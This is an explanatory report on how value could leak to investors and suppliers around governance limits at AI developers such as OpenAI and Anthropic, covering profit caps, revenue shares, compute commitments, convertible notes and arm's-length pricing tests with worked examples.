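# Auditing indirect benefit flows around an AI developer's stated governance limits

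## What does it mean for value to leak around a governance limit?

A governance limit is a stated rule on how much an owner or insider may earn, own or control in a company. Several developers of advanced AI have such rules, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies need enormous sums for computing power, and both have committed to serving a public purpose as well as their shareholders. They use the limits to try to raise this money without giving up the public purpose. For example, an investor may get a large return but not an unlimited one, or a large stake without the votes that usually come with it.

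Each limit applies to particular payments, shares or votes, but the people it binds often have other dealings with the developer. An investor may also rent it computers, license its models, or own a firm that sells it data. Value leaks around the limit when the price in one of those contracts favours the investor, because the limit does not cover that gain. Such a contract is not leakage in itself, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the price is fair with the information they have.

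### Six kinds of limit

A profit cap limits the total return an investor may receive, and any further profit goes elsewhere. OpenAI (2019) adopted one when it created a for-profit arm under its nonprofit parent. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. The cap applied to the returns investors and employees received on their stakes, with each multiple negotiated in advance. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and its investors now hold ordinary equity.

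A revenue share is a contract that pays a partner a percentage of the developer's sales, whether or not the developer makes a profit. These payments can also be capped. OpenAI pays a revenue share to Microsoft, its main outside investor, and Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the payments would run through 2030 at an unchanged percentage, subject to a total cap. Microsoft published neither the percentage nor the cap. Quartz (2026) put the rate at 20%, citing a CNBC source. The $38 billion cap reported in Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* comes from a person who spoke to The Information. If both figures are right, the payments would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales subject to the share. The cap applies to Microsoft and counts cash paid under that one contract.

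An ownership cap is a contractual limit on how much of a company one investor may own. Amazon has lent Anthropic money through notes that can convert into shares, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. Because the cap applies to shares and restricts conversion, Amazon could own 14.6% of Anthropic when it listed in November 2026 and still hold a large further claim as debt.

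Nonprofit control depends on votes, not money. Under the commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the directors of the for-profit company, so Microsoft's 27% stake gives it no power to appoint a director.

A charitable purpose binds the people who run a nonprofit. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit board would see that the organisation carries out the charitable purpose in its founding certificate. Compliance depends on how the directors use the assets, and there is no numerical limit to check. Anthropic is under a similar but looser rule. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's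 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

A conflict-of-interest rule restricts who may take a decision. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, only board members without a financial stake in the for-profit partnership could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Anthropic lets a trust with "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of its directors. The effect of these rules depends on which stakes count. OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentioned stakes in its partnership, so that wording would not have covered a director's shares in a supplier to OpenAI, though other board policies might have.

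Someone with access to the books can check caps on profit, revenue share and ownership against a number, but rules on control, purpose and conflicts have no numerical threshold. Directors who knowingly overpay an owner might still be failing the charitable purpose, even if the developer caps no one's returns.

### Putting a number on the benefit

An indirect benefit is value that reaches an owner or insider other than as a dividend, share sale or salary. To measure the benefit from a contract, an auditor has to know the arm's-length price, which is the price that independent parties would have agreed for the same thing on the same terms.

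Tax law has the best-developed version of the idea, because companies under common control can shift profit between countries through the prices they charge one another. Under the US regulations (eCFR), the test is whether the results match those that unconnected taxpayers would have reached in the same transaction under the same circumstances. Identical transactions are rare, so the test generally relies on comparable ones.

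With an arm's-length price in hand, the sum is short:

**Total benefit = counted payments + (price paid − arm's-length price) × quantity**

Counted payments are the payments the limit measures, such as an investor's returns under a profit cap. The bracket is the overcharge per unit when the developer is the buyer. When the developer is the seller, an owner gains from a low price, so the bracket becomes (arm's-length price − price paid).

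An investor whose total return is capped at $10 billion might also run data centres and sell the developer 1 billion GPU-hours a year, a GPU-hour being the use of one AI chip for one hour. Suppose the developer pays $2.40 per GPU-hour while independent buyers pay $2.00 for the same thing. The investor then gains an extra $400 million a year, or $2 billion over five years, all of it outside the cap. If it also reaches the cap, it receives $12 billion in total, a fifth more than the limit appears to allow.

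Reaching the cap also gives the investor a stronger incentive to overcharge the developer. Each dollar of overcharge reduces the developer's profit by a dollar. Suppose the investor is entitled to 30% of that profit until it reaches the cap. Before then, the $400 million overcharge costs the investor $120 million in lost profit share, so its net gain is $280 million a year. Once the investor has reached the cap, any further profit would have gone to someone else, such as a nonprofit parent, so the investor keeps the whole $400 million.

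The leak estimate depends on $2.00 being the fair price. If the developer also got guaranteed capacity, and independent buyers would have paid $2.30 for the same deal, the leak shrinks to $100 million a year. If the fair price is $2.40, there is no leak.

"Price" has to include every term with a cash value. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom, a chip company that also agreed to buy Anthropic shares, takes up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for equipment rent. The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions. On the full amount, each percentage point above what an independent lender would charge would be worth $420 million a year to Broadcom, and each point below would be worth the same to Anthropic. An auditor who compared only the rent would miss any value transferred through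 the interest rate, although 9% may well be what any lender would ask of a young company with such heavy commitments.

Shares also have a price. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Other investors had bought in at $380 billion in February and had since made offers at more than $800 billion. At $800 billion, Amazon's new shares would have cost about $11.4 billion, so applying the formula directly gives a benefit of $6.4 billion. That figure is uncertain because the offers were not completed sales. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower price in exchange for other terms it wanted, since Amazon was about to start supplying it with computing under a ten-year commitment.

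### Fair contracts, mispriced contracts and payments no limit covers

Arguments about these deals often run together three situations that call for different responses.

A fair contract with an owner does not leak value. In the GPU example, the developer pays the investor $2.4 billion a year. Adding all of that to the investor's returns would overstate the leak sixfold, because $2 billion of it pays for computing that the developer would have had to buy from someone. The actual leak is $400 million. At the fair price of $2.00 an hour, it would be zero, however big the contract.

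A fairly priced contract can still create conflicts of interest. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once, with conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The company and its critic largely agree about the conflicts, and neither alleges in these remarks that anyone paid the wrong price.

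The bracket in the formula is nonzero when a contract is mispriced, which can happen without bad faith. A developer desperate for chips may accept poor terms from an owner, but if a stranger would have got the same terms, they are arm's-length terms and no value has leaked. The auditor therefore has to ask how the ownership tie changed the terms.

Some payments were never covered by the limit. In its April 2026 announcement, Microsoft listed the capped revenue share alongside a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and its position as a major shareholder. The cap applies only to the revenue share, so Microsoft can make any amount on its shares without a breach, and it has hidden nothing. Anthropic's ownership limits work similarly for Google. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares, and if the purchase would take it over a contractual threshold, the agreement allows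 a smaller share count with a note for the remainder, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The threshold limits Google's shares but not its lending. People may reasonably think that these limits should be wider, but that is an objection to the drafting, which an audit of prices can't settle.

### Tunnelling, and value that flows the other way

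Economists call the outward movement of value tunnelling. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, defined it as the removal of a firm's assets and profits to enrich its controlling shareholders. According to NBER's *Tunneling Directs Profits to Controlling Shareholders*, the term comes from countries moving to a market economy, where corporate assets disappeared as if through underground tunnels. A transfer can defeat the purpose of a governance limit even when it is legal. Johnson and colleagues argued that tunnelling can be substantial in developed countries too, sometimes with the law's effective approval.

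The definition fits AI developers imperfectly. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither is a controlling shareholder because they hold nonvoting shares, which carry a claim on value but generally no vote. The legal article *Law and Tunneling* widens the term to include transfers to managers who do not control the company, which brings in executives. Neither version clearly covers a supplier with a large nonvoting stake and a strong bargaining position. The formula still works for such a supplier because it does not depend on who has the votes.

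Value can also flow inward. If the investor in the GPU example charged $1.70 an hour, the second term would be minus $300 million a year, a subsidy from the investor to the developer. Academics call this propping. In the model in *Propping and Tunnelling* (2003), a commitment to bail out a struggling project can raise its value, because the entrepreneur then has less reason to expropriate investors while returns are temporarily low. An auditor should look at more than one year, because an owner might undercharge while the developer is short of cash and overcharge later.

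A price far from arm's length can also serve a developer's mission. The California Attorney General obtained a term requiring OpenAI's for-profit company to give its nonprofit parent reasonable services and resources, including access to models and staff, without compensation. If a private investor controlled the company and received these services for free, the arrangement would look like textbook tunnelling. Here, the resources go to the body that the limits exist to protect.

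### Four routes, and who is looking

Four routes matter most for AI developers. A developer can license its models to an owner for too little. It can pay an owner too much for computing, or sign a minimum-spend commitment, a promise to pay a set sum even if it uses less. It can overpay for an owner's data or hand over its own for too little. Finally, value can leak through affiliated companies. If an executive owns part of a firm that sells to the developer, a generous contract makes that stake more valuable without the developer paying the executive. Disclosure law deals with such ties through the idea of a related party, a person or company close enough to the developer that the rules cover their dealings.

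Investors, journalists, researchers and regulators might check these routes, but they start from very different positions. Anyone can calculate the value when the price is public. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the final prospectus to work out that seven suppliers' $26 billion bought 313.3 million Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83, and that Amazon's notes represented 1.84 billion shares worth about $152.8 billion. Outsiders can't do the same for Anthropic's chips. Rijo found that the company blacked out the prices per chip pod in the contracts it filed, under a US rule that lets a filer omit terms it treats as both confidential and immaterial. Investors therefore know what Anthropic has promised to spend, but not the price or quantity needed for the formula.

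Journalists sometimes get a missing term from a source, as with the reported $38 billion cap. Regulators can demand documents within their powers. California's attorney general may hire experts, at the OpenAI nonprofit's expense, to review a short list of events that includes a change of control of the company but not supply contracts.

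## How could value pass around OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI's profit cap lasted from 2019 to October 2025. Microsoft, the largest investor under the cap, put in about $13 billion. It also sold OpenAI computing, held a licence to its technology and took a percentage of its sales. Neither company has published the full contracts. Much of what outsiders know about them came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of betraying its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it. Both companies denied this, and the court dismissed the case, CBS News reported.

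### A cap that rose every year

When OpenAI announced the cap in 2019, it limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment and expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), and OpenAI said later investors would have different caps.

In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that OpenAI's profit cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". The technology news site GeekWire, which found the email among the trial exhibits, reports that Hood expected Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, to bring in far more than any capped return if OpenAI succeeded. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support their case, so the record is incomplete.

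Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI, $10 billion, in January 2023. A person familiar with the deal told Fortune (2023) that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a set cap. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a Microsoft board memo from that month gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, about seven times Microsoft's total investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a goal, but it was also a ceiling, because any profits left after all the targets were met were to go to the nonprofit.

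The $92 billion was due to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Leaving out inflation and any payouts along the way:

**Microsoft's cap after n increases = $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ**

That gives $110 billion after one increase, $191 billion after four and $570 billion after ten. The Information and The Economist had reported the 20% rise in 2023, but the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The public therefore had a 2019 statement that multiples would probably fall in later rounds, but no official word that the caps themselves would grow.

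The increases would have come out of the nonprofit's share. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to meet every investor's target under the 2023 terms. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total, and beyond that it would get only what remained. If OpenAI had paid out $852 billion, its valuation at the time of the trial, targets of $275 billion would have left $577 billion for the nonprofit. After six annual increases, the targets would have totaled about $821 billion, leaving about $31 billion. This calculation applies the same growth rate to every target and leaves out investors who arrived after 2023.

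Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could as easily have been zero, and that Microsoft had spent heavily on OpenAI beyond the $13 billion. According to CBS News, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who teach law at New York University and Harvard, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. Coates said it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

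### What replaced the cap

The October 2025 recapitalisation turned these claims into shares. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at roughly $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%. The value of Microsoft's stake is no longer capped, and it was already higher than the $110 billion that the cap would have reached after one increase.

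Microsoft had to agree to OpenAI's recapitalisation. Its first $1 billion made up 85% of the money investors had contributed, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure and distributions to partners. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that these rights covered the recapitalisation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also reviewed the recapitalisation and attached conditions.

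Whether the Foundation did well from the exchange depends largely on when OpenAI would otherwise have paid its investors. The Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion by the time of the trial. In the example above, the old terms would have given it $577 billion if the payout came early and $31 billion if it came late.

The new structure also changed what Microsoft would gain from an overpriced contract. Under the 2023 terms, each dollar of overcharge would have reduced Microsoft's share of the profit by nearly 50 cents until it reached its cap, and by nothing after that. Microsoft now has 27% of the shares, so it would lose about 27 cents of each dollar however much it had already earned, and the Foundation would lose about 26 cents. Since 2025, an overpriced contract would move value from the Foundation and the other shareholders to Microsoft without taking Microsoft over any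 limit on its total return.

### The revenue share

A share of profit pays nothing in a year without profit, but a share of revenue is due as soon as there are sales:

**Revenue share = rate × sales**

**Profit share = rate × (sales − costs), or zero if costs are higher**

OpenAI had sales of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron saw and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. At the reported rate of 20%, the revenue share would be about $2.6 billion if it applied to all those sales. A profit share would have paid nothing, whatever its rate, because OpenAI made a loss.

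The revenue share is also a cost to OpenAI, so it reduces the profit left for everyone else. In a hypothetical later year with sales of $100 billion and costs of $70 billion before the revenue share, Microsoft would take $20 billion, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If Microsoft also took half of that profit, roughly as the 2023 terms provided, it would receive $25 billion of the $30 billion that remained after other costs.

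Microsoft might never reach its cap if the $20 billion didn't count towards it. Suppose OpenAI paid the same amounts every year and the 20% increase applied to whatever part of the $92 billion was still unpaid. If both payments counted, Microsoft would reach its cap in the eighth year. If only the $5 billion profit share counted, it would never reach the cap, because the first increase alone would add $18.4 billion. Microsoft would then keep receiving its profit share indefinitely, and the nonprofit would never receive the excess that the cap was meant to give it.

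No public document shows which version the contract used. The 2019 announcement capped "economic returns for investors and employees", which could cover either. Trial coverage by the local news site Piedmont Exedra lists payments for Azure, a profit share, and a return on equity as three sources of income for Microsoft. All three could still count towards one total, so the list is only weak evidence that the cap excluded some of them.

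Under the October 2025 agreement, the revenue share would continue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The agreement also spread the payments over a longer period.

### The licence

Microsoft builds products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models. It earns money from the licence by selling these products to its own customers, so OpenAI makes no payment that a cap could count. The $92 billion was a redemption amount, meaning money paid out on Microsoft's stake, so profits from Copilot almost certainly fell outside it. Outsiders would need to see the contract to rule out a clause that included them.

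The licence has grown since 2019. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that year that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and the deal covered only technology short of AGI. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model in 2020. The 2023 agreement extended its access to AGI and let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, about a tenth of OpenAI's engineers by Nadella's account. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, but excluded consumer hardware. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever came first. In April 2026 the two companies made the licence non-exclusive.

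The price Microsoft paid for the licence is hard to isolate because the same $13 billion also bought its stake. If $4 billion of it was a licence fee, then only $9 billion was an investment, and a $92 billion cap was about ten times that investment instead of seven. Counting more of the money as a licence fee makes the licence look more fairly priced and the cap look more generous. An auditor would have to divide the $13 billion before testing the licence's price or the cap's generosity.

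According to the accounts Zitron saw, Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, but Zitron does not report what the money was for. Microsoft had already paid for its licence through its investments, so the $303 million is not a measure of the licence's price.

The trial exhibits show some of how the two sides bargained. In February 2021, during negotiations over the second investment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and offered to move significantly from the term sheet. This could mean that OpenAI was giving way to an owner that already held a veto. It could also be what a young company that needed billions would have written to an unrelated investor, in which case the terms would still be arm's-length. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, Nadella said the licence was broad because Microsoft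 had handed much of its core AI development to OpenAI and needed assured access to the results.

### Cloud purchases and the $250 billion commitment

Azure has brought Microsoft the most cash of the three. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. Another $6.05 billion was cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers. Zitron's report does not separate cloud bills from the revenue share. If the revenue share reached its $2.6 billion maximum and was all counted in cost of revenue, about $3.4 billion of that category would be left for computing and other services.

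In a 2019 email, Hood treated Azure income as separate from the capped return, which is the best available evidence that cloud payments did not count towards the cap. Counting them in full would also be odd, because most of the money might only cover Microsoft's chips and electricity.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing provider. Each percentage point above the fair price would be worth $2.5 billion to Microsoft, and each point below it would be worth the same amount to OpenAI. The announcement omitted the prices and the schedule. It also omitted what OpenAI would owe if it used less, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $250 billion is a minimum-spend commitment.

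Microsoft's early computing prices seem to have favoured OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft gave OpenAI a discount and expected promotional benefits in return. An auditor would have to set that discount against any later overcharge. The auditor would also have to estimate what the promotion was worth, because a supplier might give the same discount to any famous customer.

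Azure could also have affected the size of the cap. People familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune that much of its value would come as computing power. A cap set as a multiple of the investment depends on the price the companies put on that computing. At a multiple of seven, overvaluing the computing by $100 million would raise the cap by about $700 million. How the companies valued it is not public.

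By March 2025, before the recapitalisation, Microsoft had taken in about $9.5 billion of revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, according to Wetter's testimony. Hood's expectation that OpenAI would pay off through sales had begun to come true while Microsoft's investment was still subject to the profit cap.

### The $38 billion cap on the revenue share

The April 2026 amendment removed the revenue share's link to AGI and reportedly set a $38 billion ceiling on the share. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites an estimate from The Information that the ceiling could save OpenAI $97 billion by 2030. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates the savings at $70 billion to $97 billion.

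The higher estimate implies that the uncapped payments would have been $135 billion, which at a 20% revenue share would require sales of $675 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* puts OpenAI's sales in the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion. If sales stayed at that level until the end of 2030, the payments would total about $22 billion and never reach the cap, so Microsoft has given up a large sum only if OpenAI grows roughly as fast as OpenAI hopes.

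To check the cap, an outsider would need to know how the contract defines revenue. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider, and a sale through Amazon might count at the price the customer pays or at the smaller amount that reaches OpenAI. The outsider would also need to know when counting starts, because a $38 billion total that includes payments made before April 2026 is a tighter limit than one that counts only later payments.

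The next thing to check is how the companies record payments. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, and the October 2025 agreement had already spread the revenue share payments over a longer period, so the amount earned in a year can differ a good deal from the amount paid. Set-off, in which two companies subtract what they owe each other and pay only the difference, would widen the gap. If OpenAI owed $3 billion in revenue share and Microsoft owed it $1 billion for something else, they could settle with a single payment of $2 billion. A cap based on cash payments would include $2 billion, and one based on amounts earned would include $3 billion. Nothing public suggests that the companies have done this to get around the cap, but a ledger of cash payments would not show it.

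Finally, an outsider would need to see whether other contracts changed at the same time. Microsoft could accept a lower revenue share in exchange for higher Azure prices, and the revenue-share payments would still stay within the $38 billion limit. The amendment also gave OpenAI the freedom to sell through other clouds, so the outsider would have to judge the terms together.

### The leaked accounts and draft prospectus

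OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors (Fortune, 2026). Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in a September interview (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), so OpenAI had no deadline forcing it to publish that year. The figures below therefore come from leaks.

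The 2025 accounts reached Zitron, who reports that the Financial Times independently verified them. They put OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, so Microsoft's $17.2 billion was about half. The later figures, for the first quarter of 2026, come from The Information's reporting on the financial statements and draft filing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, relays its finding that OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing, that did not appear as debt. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article from a Chinese financial news site, gives more of the detail on related parties:

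- About 45% of OpenAI's first-quarter spending went to related parties, as did 72% of its cost of revenue.
- Related parties supplied $758 million of its revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier.
- OpenAI paid for some of its computing with $488 million of its own shares.
- It allocated nearly $5 billion of losses to outside partners in a data-centre joint venture.

PitchBook calculates that OpenAI spent about $12.7 billion in the quarter on an adjusted basis, or $2.22 for each dollar it earned. 45% of that would be roughly $5.7 billion, as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter. Related-party spending on that scale is too large for an auditor to ignore, but an auditor can't judge prices from the percentage. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing, and the few companies able to supply it include several of its investors.

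The $758 million went the other way, to OpenAI, and was about 13% of its quarterly sales. An investor that bought more than it needed, or paid too much, would be subsidising OpenAI and making its growth look stronger before a listing. If the revenue share applied to these sales, Microsoft would also collect 20%, about $152 million. The growth could equally have an innocent cause, since large technology companies are natural customers for AI and several have invested in OpenAI.

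Because OpenAI paid for computing in shares, an audit needs to check the price of both. If the supplier received its shares at 10% below what other investors would have paid, it would get about $542 million of stock for a $488 million bill, and the extra $54 million would not be recorded as an overcharge. Paying in shares also dilutes the other owners, including the Foundation. The reports do not give the valuation that OpenAI used.

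### The Windfall Clause and the meaning of profit

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a different kind of limit, the Windfall Clause. A developer that signed it would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The size of the profits would be judged against world economic output, and the share donated would rise in steps, like income tax.

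The same contracts can weaken both a profit cap, which limits what each investor receives, and the Windfall Clause, which depends on what the developer earns. Suppose a developer has pledged to donate 20% of its annual profit above $100 billion. With sales of $300 billion and costs of $180 billion, it makes $120 billion and owes $4 billion. If it also pays an investor a 10% revenue share, its costs rise by $30 billion, its profit falls to $90 billion, and it owes nothing. An overpriced computing contract would have the same effect. Such payments also let an investor receive more than a profit cap allows, because they do not count as returns.

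The pledge would also need to name one measure of profit. OpenAI's 2025 accounts contain at least three. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion, its net loss was $60.4 billion, and the net loss attributable to the company was $38.5 billion. The net loss exceeded the operating loss mainly because OpenAI recorded a $41.6 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which are claims that can turn into shares. The attributable loss was smaller than the net loss because the accounts assigned part of it to other owners. A profitable company could show gaps just as wide, so a pledge based on one measure might require a donation in a year when a pledge based on another required none.

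O'Keefe and colleagues considered the risk that a signatory would assign its profits to a parent, subsidiary or sister company. Drafters can address this by counting the profits of the whole corporate group. That count would still miss profit that OpenAI moved to Microsoft by contract, because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI but does not control it, and so is outside the group. A pledge based on sales would be harder to reduce in this way but, like Microsoft's revenue share, could require payments from a developer that was making a loss.

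## How do compute contracts carry value to investors who are also suppliers?

Anthropic buys much of its computing from four of its shareholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it data-centre capacity, and Broadcom leases it chips. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), which required it to publish its main contracts. Outsiders therefore know far more about these deals than about Microsoft's Azure contract with OpenAI.

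### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic described minimum-spend commitments to three cloud companies in its October prospectus, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms. Two of the minimums grew before the listing. The later Google figure below comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which covers a November 2 amendment. Cape Fear Advisors found the later Microsoft figure in the final prospectus.

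| Supplier | Minimum in October | Later figure | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | $47.2 billion | June 2033 |

The later figures add up to about $279 billion, which Anthropic owes no matter how little computing it uses. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, but it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

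The contracts with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are much easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under them by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027 after paying a small part of the $120.5 billion.

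In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes about $213.8 billion of that as uncertain, because a party can end the contract or because the supplier still needs finance, buildings or permits. An auditor looking for leaks should therefore start from the minimums rather than the total.

### High prices and unused capacity

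A supplier gains most directly by charging more than an arm's-length price. Each percentage point of overcharge on $279 billion would give the three cloud companies about $2.8 billion over the years Anthropic pays its bills. The price per unit of computing would reveal any overcharge, but Anthropic blacked out those prices in the contracts it filed.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The seller may have been SpaceX, which did not buy shares in the offering. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion that quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If SpaceX was the seller, the suppliers that own Anthropic shares were charging less than one that had bought none. This is only weak evidence that the shareholders'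 prices are fair, because buyers usually pay extra for the freedom to leave early.

An investor that also supplies compute gains more from each dollar it overcharges when its stake is smaller. Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into shares. Each dollar of overcharge would then cost Amazon about 24 cents through its claim on Anthropic's profits, for a net gain of 76 cents. Google owns 13.4% and would keep about 87 cents. An ownership cap therefore cannot prevent overcharging and might even encourage it.

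Amazon also has a strong reason not to overcharge Anthropic. At the offering price, its Anthropic shares and notes were worth about $289 billion, more than twice what Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud by 2036. An overcharge large enough to slow Anthropic's growth would probably cost Amazon more in the value of its stake than it brought in.

A minimum-spend commitment can benefit a supplier even when the unit price is fair. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11.0 billion a year. If Anthropic needed only $8 billion of computing in a year with that minimum, it would pay $3 billion for computing it didn't use, and Amazon might be able to rent the idle machines to someone else. This would happen when Anthropic was selling less than it had planned, so Amazon would collect the money as a supplier while its Anthropic shares were probably losing value. Other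 shareholders would not have this protection. An outsider would need to compare Anthropic's actual spending with each year's minimum to detect the benefit.

Anthropic risks a shortfall because its customers have committed to far less than it has. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. A shortfall does not look imminent, though, because Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year after September 2026 and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering.

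A minimum purchase commitment can also be a fair trade. The buyer gets reserved capacity and a lower price, and the supplier gets a customer it can count on while it builds capacity. To value the commitment, an auditor would compare the discount Anthropic received with the discount an independent buyer would get for the same commitment.

### Finance that arrives as Anthropic buys more

Google and Amazon have both agreed to provide more money as Anthropic grows. Google offered up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030 if it meets revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. Google used its option to buy $10 billion of shares in the offering, which reduces the $20 billion by up to $10 billion. Amazon offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each available when Anthropic reaches a computing-capacity milestone in its Amazon contracts.

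Anthropic receives investment as its computing bills rise, and the suppliers receive new shares in return. Amazon also gains sales, because Anthropic has to use more of Amazon's computing to receive the money. Value could leak to a supplier that pays too little for its shares. Before Anthropic's listing, an auditor would have had to estimate the market price. Now the auditor can compare the price of each new block of shares with that day's Nasdaq price, provided Anthropic publishes the date and terms.

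The conditions could also influence which supplier Anthropic chooses. If a rival cloud offered slightly cheaper computing, Anthropic might still buy from Amazon to qualify for the next $5 billion. Whether that would leave Anthropic worse off depends on how good Amazon's financing terms are. Anthropic withheld the capacity units in Amazon's milestones and the revenue targets in Google's agreement, so outsiders cannot work out how strong the incentive is.

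### Notes that pay the chip rent

Anthropic owes Broadcom about $125.2 billion of rent on chips over five years. It can pay up to $42 billion of that, about a third, in 9% notes instead of cash. Rijo found that the rate rises to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms.

Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash each quarter. Broadcom adds it to the debt, so the next quarter's interest is slightly larger:

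**Debt after n quarters = note × (1 + annual rate ÷ 4)ⁿ**

If Anthropic left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, the balance would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% interest or about $1.90 billion at 13%. Anthropic keeps its cash while it builds its business. Broadcom earns interest as well as rent but bears the risk that Anthropic never pays.

To test the rent and the interest rate together, an auditor would start with the purchase price of the chips and subtract their expected value at the end of the lease. The auditor would then calculate the single interest rate at which all of Anthropic's rent and interest payments would repay the remaining cost. If that rate were well above what independent lenders charge companies of similar risk, value would be moving to Broadcom. This calculation requires the purchase price, which is not public.

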